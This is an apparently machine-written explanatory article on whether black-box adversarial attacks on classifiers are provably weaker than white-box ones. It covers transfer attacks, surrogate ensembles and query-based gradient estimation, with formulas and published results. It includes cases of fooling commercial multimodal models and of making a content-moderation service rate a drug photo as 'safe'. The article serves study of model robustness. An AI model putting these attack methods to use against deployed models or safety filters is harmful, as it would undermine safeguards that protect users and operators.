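# Black-box and white-box adversarial attacks: is the gap a provable limit?

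## What the two kinds of attack are and what a ceiling would mean

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers sort these attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output for every input. A black-box attacker cannot look inside the model and can at most send it inputs and read the answers.

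White-box attacks usually succeed more often than black-box attacks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the common view that black-box attacks are much weaker, though also much more realistic. Whether they have to be weaker is less clear. An attacker without the weights lacks information, and perhaps no method could ever make up for that. Alternatively, existing attacks may search badly. A published pair of success rates, one for each kind of attack, fits both explanations, so the first task is to define what a limit on black-box attacks would be.

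### One altered photograph

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed the image's pixel values by an amount too small for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

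They chose the shifts with the weights in hand. A network's loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network with weights θ is about an input x whose correct label is y. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every number in the image, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The perturbation is then

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

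so that each number moves by the same amount ε in whichever direction does the harm. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the large effect of such small steps by addition. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, the steps together change the sum by εmn. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with n, and an image has a great many inputs.

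The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. In this example it limits how much any single number can change (the ℓ∞ norm); other researchers limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ₂ norm). Success rates are comparable only under the same norm and budget. They also depend on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label.

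The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. The comparison here covers only evasion, so a white-box attacker reads the model's weights but does not change them. An attacker who could change the weights could make the model err at will and would not need to search for a perturbation.

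### Levels of access

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may be able to query the model. Everything in between is "gray-box". For the question of a ceiling, the weights are the important part of white-box knowledge because the attacker needs them to compute gradients. The black-box category needs to be divided further. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt and what each answer contains.

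An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient at any input and run the model privately as often as they like. Without the weights, the most informative access an attacker can have is an interface that returns the score for every class. For a classifier with a thousand classes, each query returns a thousand numbers. If a slight change to the panda picture lowers the "panda" score from 57.7% to 57.6%, the attacker can see the drop, and can estimate the gradient from many such differences.

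Many commercial services return only the top few scores. Suya and colleagues give the example of Google's Cloud Vision, which uses tens of thousands of labels, so a full list of scores would be of little use to an ordinary customer. Other services can return the label alone, as when a face-recognition tool returns only "match" or "no match". The attacker then learns nothing from a change to the image until the change is large enough to flip the label.

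Attackers with the least access can't query the target model. For example, someone who writes malware to evade the classifier on a victim's computer may never get to test it there. They can still build the attack on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that the target makes the same mistake.

The number of queries an attacker can make is independent of what each answer contains. Rate limits, fees and the risk of detection usually keep that number low. Suya and colleagues describe an exception in which the model runs on the attacker's own machine, inside a hardware enclave that encrypts its weights. The attacker can then query the model without these limits but cannot read its weights.

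Limiting what an attacker can see of a model does not correct the model's errors. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a classifier that returns probabilities is switched to return only the most likely class. An attacker can no longer follow small changes in the "cat" probability, but the model still classifies every image as it did before, so its errors remain and are only harder to find.

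### Four success rates

The errors that exist and the errors that an attacker can find therefore need separate names. Let V, the true vulnerability, be the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget makes the model err, whether or not anyone can find it. With f(x) for the model's label and h(x) for the correct one,

V = P[there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ h(x)],

where the probability runs over the inputs that the model is meant to handle. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, call this quantity the adversarial risk. It depends on the model, the inputs and ε, and not at all on the attacker.

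Let W be the best white-box success rate measured on the model, and B the best measured black-box rate. The dispute is about a fourth quantity, the black-box ceiling B*. This is the highest success rate that any black-box method, including those not yet invented, could reach with a stated number of queries, type of feedback and amount of computation. No attack can succeed where no successful perturbation exists, so W and B* are both at most V. B is at most B* if the experimenters kept to the stated limits.

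The measured gap between the two kinds of attack is W − B. Adding and subtracting B* splits it:

W − B = (W − B*) + (B* − B).

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to access, which no black-box method could close. The second is the optimisation shortfall, the difference between the best possible black-box method and the best one so far.

Invented numbers can show how much the meaning of a measured gap depends on the ceiling, B*. Suppose that V is 50%, W is 44% and B is 16%, so the measured gap is 28 points. If B* is 40%, only 4 of those points come from lack of access, and better black-box methods could close the other 24. Here is the same gap with different ceilings.

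| Ceiling B* | Due to access (W − B*) | Optimisation shortfall (B* − B) | Measured gap (W − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 points | 24 points | 28 points |
| 20% | 24 points | 4 points | 28 points |
| 47% | −3 points | 31 points | 28 points |

An experimenter normally sees only W and B, which are identical in every row. B alone does not indicate B* either, because known black-box methods generally carry no guarantee of success, as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes. In *RobustBlack* (2024), a black-box attack called TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of inputs against an ordinary version of the image classifier ResNet50, and on 3.56% against a version built to resist attack. The low figure could mean that the resistant network has few adversarial examples (a small V), that it has plenty but black-box attackers cannot reach them, or that TREMBA searches in the wrong places.

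In the row with a ceiling of 47%, the attacker appears to have done better without access to the model. This need not be an error, because W is also a measurement, and white-box attacks can miss inputs that would fool the model. The gradient gives the best direction for a small step from the current input, but following it does not reliably lead to the worst input in the permitted region. The loss rises and falls across that region, so the search can stop at a minor peak.

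Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much such searches miss. They worked with networks whose units output either zero or their own input, whichever is larger. A yes-or-no variable can represent which of the two each unit outputs, so the network can be written as a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. A solver can then look for an input within the budget at which a wrong label scores higher than the right one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the original input has no adversarial example within the budget. Running the solver to completion on every test image gives the exact value of V for that test set.

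For one small classifier of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.4 on pixel values between 0 and 1, V was 48.98%. Projected gradient descent, a strong white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps, reached 39.22%. Both figures include the 26.13% of images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation, so the attack found only about 13 of the roughly 23 percentage points that perturbations add. At ε = 0.1, on a network of the same design trained for that budget, the attack came much closer, reaching 4.11% when the exact value was 4.38%. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack tends to miss an input when its nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the budget.

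So W is a lower bound on V, sometimes a loose one, and B* can lie between them. Measured black-box rates have sometimes exceeded measured white-box rates. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples so that it would resist them. It then erred on 17.9% of the examples computed from its own gradients and on 19.6% of those computed on an earlier network. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) tested attacks on software that judges whether two pieces of compiled code are alike, and a black-box attack matched or beat the white-box attack tested beside it. Since B cannot exceed B*, W − B* was negative wherever the black-box attack did better.

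A white-box attacker can run the model privately and so imitate any black-box method, given enough computation to answer the queries the method would have sent. The best possible white-box attack is therefore never worse than the best possible black-box one, and a negative W − B* is evidence that the white-box attacks tried so far are poor. Poor white-box attacks can also make W − B* understate the disadvantage of lacking white-box access. In the first row of the table, the black-box ceiling is 4 points below W but 10 points below V.

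On small networks, researchers can avoid the trouble by using V in place of W. Tjeng and colleagues checked the full digit test set in about ten hours on eight processors, and on a network with 107,496 units the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes that solving these mixed-integer programs can take a great deal of computation, and published comparisons of attacks on large models generally have no exact V to compare against.

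Even an exact V is exact only for the mathematical description of a network, and the program that runs may differ from that description because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with a deliberately sabotaged digit classifier that labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. An effect that large should not be expected in a network that hasn't been sabotaged, but a V computed for one kind of arithmetic is not automatically exact for another.

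### Why a ceiling needs a budget

A digital image consists of finitely many numbers, each with finitely many possible values, so only finitely many images lie within ε of the panda. A black-box attacker with unlimited queries and computing time can send every one of them to the classifier and keep any that it labels wrongly. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, this search finds a successful perturbation for every input that has one, so B* equals V. The attacker needs only the label, because that is enough to see whether the answer is wrong.

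Głuch and Urbanke reach the same conclusion by treating black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale measured in queries. As the number of queries grows without limit, the attacker learns exactly how the classifier labels every input, which is as useful for finding errors as having the weights. A claim that black-box attacks can never exceed 40% on some model is therefore false if V is above 40% and the model answers queries, though it could be true of attacks limited to ten thousand queries.

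The attacker must search the same set of inputs over which V is defined. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change to the panda was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and was too small to alter the 8-bit version. An attacker who can upload only 8-bit image files could not submit that perturbation. For this attacker, V has to count errors among 8-bit images, so it may be smaller.

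Trying every possible change is hopeless in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each may stay as it is or move one level up or down, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 candidates, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Knowing the weights makes the search far faster. A digit image has only 784 pixels, but the same one-level changes already give about 10³⁷⁴ candidates. Tjeng and colleagues allowed far larger changes, yet took only about five seconds per image to determine whether any of them would fool the model. Their solver used the weights to rule out huge regions of candidates at once, while a query tests a single candidate. However, this compares a good white-box method with the crudest black-box one. A cleverer black-box attacker would not try everything, and B* is meant to express how much better such an attacker could do.

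A budget has to specify the number of queries, the type of feedback and the amount of computation. With no queries, the exhaustive search fails because the attacker can list every candidate but cannot test any. With a moderate number, the type of feedback starts to matter, since a list of scores may give the attacker more information than a label.

A useful ceiling must also cover only methods chosen before the attacker knows which model they will face. If the target model and the test images are fixed in advance, some computer program exists that already contains the right perturbations. It needs no queries and succeeds at the rate V. Nobody knows how to write that program without the weights, but it counts as a "possible method", so it would make every ceiling equal to V. Głuch and Urbanke avoid this by keeping the attacker ignorant of the training sample. Their attacker knows the task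 and the learning algorithm, and has to commit to a method that works with high probability over the classifiers that the algorithm might have produced.

### Two explanations of the gap

One argument for a real limit is that each query gives the attacker only a little information. Suppose the answers received so far fit two different classifiers, only one of which misclassifies a certain altered image. The attacker cannot tell which classifier is the target without more queries. A label chosen from a thousand classes carries at most about ten bits, while the boundaries between a network's classes can be very intricate. Głuch and Urbanke argue that when these boundaries depend heavily on a training sample the attacker has not seen, the attacker needs many queries to come close to white-box performance. They allow the attacker unlimited computation, so the only obstacle is missing knowledge.

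The argument can also rest on computation. The model's answers might determine where its errors are, but finding the errors from those answers might take impractically long, while someone with the weights could find them quickly. The exhaustive search doesn't refute either version of the argument, because both concern budgets far smaller than the search would need.

The opposing view is that the gap mostly reflects the present state of search methods. The same adversarial examples exist for every attacker, as in OpenAI's thought experiment, and attackers have found ways to search for them without the weights. Many kinds of attack also remain little studied. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed expressly for services that return the top few scores, although they consider this the most likely setting for an attack on a deployed classifier. They also showed that some claimed improvements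 disappeared when the older attack was given the same resources as the new one. If researchers are still finding such errors in the rankings, the current value of B is a weak guide to what is possible. This view does not require B* to equal V, only that B* − B makes up most of the measured gap.

Experiments can disprove a proposed ceiling but cannot establish one. A single better attack raises B, and with it the lowest value that B* could have. A long run of failed attacks does not lower the highest value that B* could have, because the ceiling also covers methods that nobody has tried. Showing that a limit exists therefore requires a mathematical proof for a stated class of models and a stated budget.

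## Attacks built on a substitute model, with no queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model without querying the target. The black-box ceiling then depends only on what the attacker already knew about the target, and one can calculate it for a simple enough model.

### How a transfer attack works

The attacker starts with a surrogate that does the same job as the target, such as a photo classifier whose weights anyone can download. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, usually one that takes many small gradient steps within the budget, and then sends the altered photo to the target.

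An attack computed on a substitute model can work on a target the attacker has never seen because two networks trained for the same task rely on many of the same input features. Let θ be the angle between the two models' loss gradients at a given input. A short step along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by about cos θ times as much as the best step of the same length. If cos θ is 0.6, the attacker gets about 60% of the largest possible increase without any access to the target. The estimate is less reliable for longer steps because both gradients change along the way.

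The white-box attack that works best on the surrogate does not necessarily transfer best. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of transfer attacks on the same 1,000 photographs with ε = 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Their usual surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and one of the targets was ViT, a vision transformer with a very different design. The table gives the share of altered photographs that each network misclassified.

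| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Errors by ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Errors by ViT (target) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one large gradient step | 49.2% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM: repeated small steps | 99.6% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM: repeated steps with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF: search for flat regions of the loss | 99.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS: random changes to image and surrogate | 99.8% | 90.6% |

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack almost perfect on ResNet-50 and worse on ViT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the search exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The later methods are designed to avoid those peculiarities. Momentum carries over part of the previous gradients, which steadies the direction of the search. MEF looks for an altered image whose neighbours also have a high loss, since a slightly different model may then also have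 a high loss on that image. OPS transforms the surrogate and randomly perturbs the image while computing gradients, so that the result does not depend on one particular network.

All these attacks used the same surrogate and ε, and made no queries. When the attacker had ViT's own weights, the best attacks in the comparison made it misclassify 100% of the photographs, so the measured gap on ViT was 92.5 points with I-FGSM and 9.4 points with OPS. At least 83 of the 92.5 points were therefore optimisation shortfall. The rates include photographs that ViT would have misclassified without any attack, but these cannot explain a difference between two attacks on the same photographs.

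An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. With T surrogates whose losses are J₁ to J_T, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

(1/T) · [J₁(x + δ, y) + … + J_T(x + δ, y)].

A change that fools several differently built networks is more likely to exploit something they have in common. Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM as the basic method and raised the error rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2% by adding three more convolutional networks to ResNet-50 as substitute models.

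Targeted attacks, which must make the target model give one chosen wrong label, transfer less well. OPS's targeted attacks succeeded on 13.0% of the photographs sent to ViT. Among the attacks that transform the input, L2T had the best targeted result on ViT, 41.5%, even though it had done worse than OPS when any wrong label counted as a success.

### A ceiling for a linear classifier

None of these rates is an upper limit. For a linear classifier, however, one can calculate the best result any attacker could achieve without queries.

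Let the target choose between two labels according to the sign of w·x + b, where the weight vector w has length 1. The size of w·x + b is then the distance from the input x to the boundary between the labels. The attacker has a surrogate with weight vector v, also of length 1, at an angle θ to w. So

w = cos θ · v + sin θ · u,

where u is a unit vector at right angles to v. The attacker knows v and θ but not u. Assume that u is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to v, whatever the input and its distance from the boundary.

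Take an input on the positive side of the boundary, correctly classified. Subtracting a perturbation δ moves it towards the boundary by

w·δ = cos θ · (v·δ) + sin θ · (u·δ).

The budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. A white-box attacker chooses δ = εw and moves the input by the full ε. An attacker who doesn't know w can get at most ε·cos θ from the first term, by choosing δ = εv. The second term averages zero for every choice of δ, because u is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. Turning δ away from v therefore reduces the guaranteed gain from the first term and adds nothing on average from the second.

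Chance also has very little effect in high dimensions. For an input of d numbers, the component of u along any fixed direction perpendicular to v has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1), or about 0.0026 for a colour photograph with 150,528 numbers.

Let cos θ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, and let the distances to the boundary be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The white-box attacker can push every input closer than 0.5 across the boundary, so it succeeds on 50%. The blind attacker can do this only for inputs closer than 0.3, so it succeeds on 30%, apart from the negligible chance term. More computation or a better search would not help the blind attacker. Here V and W are both 50% and B* is 30%, so the whole gap of 20 points is due to access.

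The 30% ceiling depends on the surrogate, however. An attacker who found a surrogate with cos θ = 0.9 would have a ceiling of 45%. The calculation takes the attacker's prior knowledge as given. For real networks, nobody knows how good a surrogate an attacker could build from the available data and computing power.

The ceiling also disappears if the target answers enough queries with exact scores. Suppose each query returns the number w·x + b. An input of all zeros returns b. An input with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere returns b plus the first weight, and moving the 1 to each other place gives the other weights. After d + 1 queries the attacker knows w exactly, chooses δ = εw and succeeds on 50%, as the white-box attacker does. That takes 785 queries for a digit image of 784 pixels and 150,529 for the colour photograph. If the service returns a probability from the usual logistic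 formula, the attacker can convert it back to the score first.

So the same classifier has a gap of 20 points with no queries and no gap with d + 1 queries. The recovery works because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, and d + 1 scores are not enough to determine its weights.

### Limits that depend on how similar the models are

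For a linear classifier, cos θ is also the cosine between the gradients of the two models' losses. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, used this gradient similarity to prove upper and lower limits on transfer between more general models. The upper limit is the relevant one for a ceiling. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, restate it for untargeted attacks with a Euclidean budget:

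P[transfer] ≤ ξₛ/Dₛ + ξₜ/Dₜ.

The left side is the share of inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The subscripts stand for surrogate and target. In each fraction ξ is the model's average loss on ordinary inputs, and the denominator is

D = m − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε².

Here m is the smallest loss the model gives to any wrong label on any ordinary input, so a large m means that every wrong label has a high loss. B is an upper limit on the size of the model's gradient. The smoothness constant σ limits how fast the gradient can change as the input changes, and a smaller σ means a smoother model. S is the largest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any input, so S equals 1 if the gradients point in exactly the same direction at even one input.

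The formula holds only if ε is small enough to keep both denominators positive. Even then it is useless if the fractions add up to more than 1. To illustrate how quickly this happens, let both models have the invented values ξ = 0.2, m = 4, B = 2 and σ = 1.

| ε | Limit on any attack, white-box included | Limit on transfer if S = 1 | Limit on transfer if S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 23% | 20% |
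| 0.8 | none | none | 64% |
| 1.0 | none | none | none |

The column for any attack follows from the same assumptions. A perturbation of length ε can raise the loss on the correct label by at most about εB and lower the loss on a wrong label by at most about the same amount. An input can therefore become an error only if its loss was already at least m − 2εB − σε². Because the average loss is ξ, at most a fraction ξ/(m − 2εB − σε²) of inputs meet this condition. This is the target's fraction in the transfer formula with S = 1.

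At ε = 0.5 the limit on transfer is weaker than the limit that already applies to white-box attacks. At ε = 0.8 the transfer limit is informative when S = 0, but the calculation gives no limit for white-box attacks, which doesn't show that one would succeed. The theorem can cap transfer between two particular models, but it does not prove a gap between the best transfer attack and the best white-box one.

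Low gradient similarity guarantees poor transfer only when both models are smooth, because S compares their gradients only at the same point. Yang and colleagues point out that two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their decision boundaries run very close together, if the boundaries zigzag enough, so an attack on one still works on the other.

Zimmer and Karame nevertheless argue that making the target less smooth lowers the limit on transfer. In the formula, a larger σ raises the limit, so their argument holds only if gradient similarity falls enough to outweigh this. Their experiments do support the practical claim that less smooth models are more robust to transfer attacks. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, gave less smooth models and improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. Raising it improved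 robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. A defender who makes transfer harder may therefore make the model easier to attack with queries, and a low transfer rate is a poor guide to the most an attacker could achieve with a larger query budget.

### What an attacker can guarantee

A different approach starts from the attacker's side and asks how badly a transfer attack can fail. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, assume that the target comes from some distribution of models the attacker never sees, while the surrogates come from another distribution the attacker has chosen. They define the risk of an adversarial example as its expected failure on a distribution of models. Their result has the form

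target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + discrepancy + sampling error + a constant,

and it holds with high probability over the choice of surrogates. Sharpness is the extra failure that a small further change to the image could cause, which is the reason for seeking flat regions as MEF does. The discrepancy measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to images that already fool the surrogates.

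The sampling error shrinks as the attacker adds surrogates but grows with the number of pixels, so a handful of surrogates may be too few for a useful guarantee. Drawing more models from the same distribution does not reduce the discrepancy. An attacker with a thousand convolutional networks might still learn little about a transformer. Because the formula gives an upper limit on failure, a large discrepancy leaves the attacker without a guarantee but does not prove that the attack will fail.

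Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume instead that the attacker knows a class of models to which the target belongs, such as all networks of a certain architecture. They treat the attack as a game between a generator, a program that turns each input into an adversarial example within the budget, and a classifier from the class, which tries to label those examples correctly. The attacker wants the generator g that causes the highest average loss φ(f, g) when f is the classifier in the class with the lowest loss against g.

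Under certain conditions the order of play makes no difference:

min over f of [max over g of φ(f, g)] = max over g of [min over f of φ(f, g)].

On the left side, the classifier is fixed first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it, as in a white-box attack. On the right side, the attacker commits to a generator before knowing the classifier. Because the two sides are equal, the best such generator causes as much average loss against the hardest classifier to attack as any white-box attack could, and at least that much against every other classifier in the class.

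This is consistent with the 20-point gap in the linear example. The target there was a random classifier near the surrogate, and knowing its particular direction helped the attacker a lot. The game's guarantee is for the worst-case target. Against an easier target, a white-box attacker can do better than the guarantee, and the blind attacker may not be able to match that. The guarantee also applies to average loss, and a higher average loss does not necessarily mean a higher success rate.

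The theorem assumes that the generator can be any function within the budget and that the set of classifiers is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two classifiers in the set also belongs to it. Linear classifiers form a convex set, and for them Bose and colleagues find the best generator explicitly. It shifts every input of a class by the same amount towards the other class. Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex set, so for them the equality holds at best approximately.

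Bose and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training two neural networks against each other. In their first test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training data. The network that generated the attacks succeeded on 87.0% of images, against 84.0% for the best earlier transfer attack they tried. When the attacker had a VGG-16 network and the target was a ResNet-18, the target's error rate was 96.1%, against 64.5% under the best earlier attack.

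### Adding more surrogates

If the limit on transfer comes from what surrogates and target do not share, success should level off as the attacker adds surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, looked at ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers. They attacked seven other classifiers with targeted attacks at ε = 8/255, using 100 photographs. The success rate followed

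success rate = α · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target and the label the attacker wants. Each doubling of T adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two.

Such a line must stop rising at 100%, if not before. In untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues reached that limit so easily that they had to cut ε to 2/255 to see any growth. For targeted attacks, they reported no flattening up to 64 surrogates. But their fitted lines typically differ from the measured rates by about five or six percentage points, so a slight bend could go unnoticed.

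Poor optimisation can also easily be mistaken for a limit on transfer. When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of many surrogates, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other and the search stalled. Methods that reduce the disagreement between gradients avoided the stall.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the returns diminish if the surrogates and the target are independent draws from the same distribution of models. The attack's expected loss then approaches that of the best blind attack, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They add that their own models do not meet this condition, so the theorem does not directly explain the measured curve.

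The linear example illustrates the theorem's prediction. Suppose that every weight vector, including the target's, is the sum of a shared part and an individual part at right angles to it and to all the other individual parts, in proportions that give any two vectors a cosine of 0.6, as before. Averaging T surrogates shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part, so the cosine between the average and the target becomes 0.6/√(0.6 + 0.4/T).

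With ε = 0.5 and the same distances as before, one surrogate gives a success rate of 30%, four give 35.9%, sixteen give 37.9% and infinitely many would give 38.7%. The white-box success rate is still 50%, because no number of surrogates reveals the individual part of the target. In this example, each doubling soon adds only about half as much as the one before. Liu and colleagues found equal gains from each doubling, so either their targets have only a small individual part or 64 surrogates were too few for the gains to start shrinking.

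*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compared ensembles of four, six and eight surrogates on seventeen image classifiers. As in earlier results, the average success rate of every attack tested rose with the number of surrogates.

Transfer attacks also work on commercial multimodal models, which take images and answer in text. Liu and colleagues built attacks on twelve public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. At ε = 16/255, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 99% of the altered pictures when the target was a cat, and a car in 52% when the target was a car. At ε = 8/255 the rates were 58% and 22%. The higher rates are harder to interpret, because a model that mentions a cat has not clearly made an error if the picture visibly contains something like one. With more surrogates, the perturbations looked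 more like the target object, and Liu and colleagues remark that at large ε the task turns into image generation.

Better methods can matter as much as more surrogates. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on ten commercial multimodal models, using the same three surrogates for each attack. The two earlier attacks had average success rates of 36.2% and 44.0%, and the new one 77.1%. On GPT-5.4, the new attack reached 77.2%, against 29.1% for the weaker of the earlier two. In a wider comparison, the strongest earlier attack trailed the new one by 11.6 points on average. The models' weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot measure a white-box success rate to compare with the 77.1% and see how much of a gap remains.

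## Estimating gradients from queries

An attacker who can query the target and see its scores can use them to estimate the target's gradient without a surrogate. A deep network's gradient changes with the image, unlike a linear classifier's, so the attacker has to estimate it again at every step. The total number of queries then depends mainly on how many each estimate takes.

### One number at a time

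The simplest method is finite differences. The attacker raises one number in the image by a small amount δ and queries the model, then lowers the same number by δ and queries again. The slope of the loss for that number is approximately

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + δeᵢ) − J(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The service returns probabilities and not a loss, but the attacker can compute the loss from them. After doing this for every number in the image, the attacker has the whole gradient and can continue exactly as a white-box attacker would.

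Estimating each gradient takes 2d queries for an image of d numbers. That is 1,568 queries for a digit image of 784 pixels, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072 numbers) and 301,056 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. An attack with ten steps needs ten gradients, so it would take about three million queries on the largest image. Comparing each changed image with the original instead reduces the number to d + 1 queries per gradient but makes the estimate less accurate.

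*ZOO* (2017) applied finite differences to deep networks and reported results comparable to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that ZOO needed hundreds of thousands of queries against an ImageNet classifier.

Later in 2017, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, compared estimated gradients with true ones on smaller images. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they attacked four classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and three CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 8 on values between 0 and 255. The attack with estimated gradients took 40 steps on each digit and 10 on each photograph, or 62,720 and 61,440 queries per image. It succeeded on 100% of the images tested for all seven networks,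 using 1,000 digits and 100 photographs.

No attack can exceed 100% success, so on those images the best success rate achievable by a black-box attack with about 62,000 queries equals the true vulnerability. The single-step success rates are below 100%, so a difference between black-box and white-box attacks could show up there. With one estimated gradient, the attack fooled one digit classifier on 92.9% of images and a 32-layer ResNet on 86.0%. On both networks, its success rate nearly matched that of the single-step white-box attack across a range of ε values.

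These rates depended heavily on which loss the attacker estimated. With the usual cross-entropy loss, computed from the probability of the correct label, the ten-step attack on a wide ResNet succeeded on only 46% of photographs. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that changing a single pixel often left that probability unchanged, so there was no slope to measure. With the same number of queries, the attack reached 100% when they used the difference between the network's raw scores for the two most likely labels, which an attacker can compute from the logarithms of the probabilities. The 54-point shortfall with cross-entropy therefore came from the choice of loss rather than from limited access to the network.

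An estimated gradient shares the weaknesses of the true one. On a digit classifier trained on single-step attacks, the single-step black-box attack succeeded on 2.8% of images, because the loss was nearly flat around the original images. Adding a small random change to each image before estimating the gradient raised the rate to 32.2%.

Bhagoji and colleagues then reduced the number of queries by changing several pixels together. The attacker divides the pixels into random groups of eight and measures one average slope per group. This lowered the single-step success rate on the digit classifier from 92.9% to 61.5%, but the 40-step attack still reached 98.4% with about 8,000 queries. With the same number of queries, the 40-step attack reached 99.9% when it measured slopes along the 100 directions in which digit images vary most. An iterated attack can evidently work with inaccurate gradient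 estimates, since later steps make up for errors in earlier ones.

They also tried random grouping on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. After 192 queries, at ε = 32, the service rated a photograph of drugs as "safe" with 96% confidence, although the drugs were still plainly visible.

### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) avoid going through the image number by number. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) introduced this attack, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) developed it further. The method tries to raise the average loss over a cloud of images scattered around x, instead of the loss at x alone. If u is a list of d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the width of the cloud, the gradient of this average is

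∇ₓ E[J(x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[J(x + σu) · u].

The right side is itself an average, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. Each random change u counts in proportion to the loss it produces, and changes that raise the loss pull the estimate towards themselves. In practice the attacker tries each change in both directions, which gives

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ · uᵢ.

This is the finite-difference formula again, with n random directions in place of the d coordinates. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the distribution of the random directions makes little difference. Setting each entry of u to +1 or −1 at random, a method known as SPSA, worked about as well as drawing the entries from a normal distribution.

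With random directions instead of coordinates, the attacker can choose n freely, and each direction provides a little information about every pixel. But the estimates are poor: when n is much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d). Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, takes images of 268,203 numbers, so 100 random directions give a cosine of about 0.019, which means the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient.

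A rough gradient estimate can still be good enough, because many images lie much closer to a decision boundary than the perturbation budget ε. Take a linear classifier and an image whose distance from the boundary is 5% of ε. The attacker needs a perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is only 0.05, which takes about 0.05² × 268,203 ≈ 670 directions, or 1,340 queries. Measuring the whole gradient would take 536,406 queries. For a linear classifier, the attacker can use the queries for one step or many with the same result, because the steps' components along the gradient add up.

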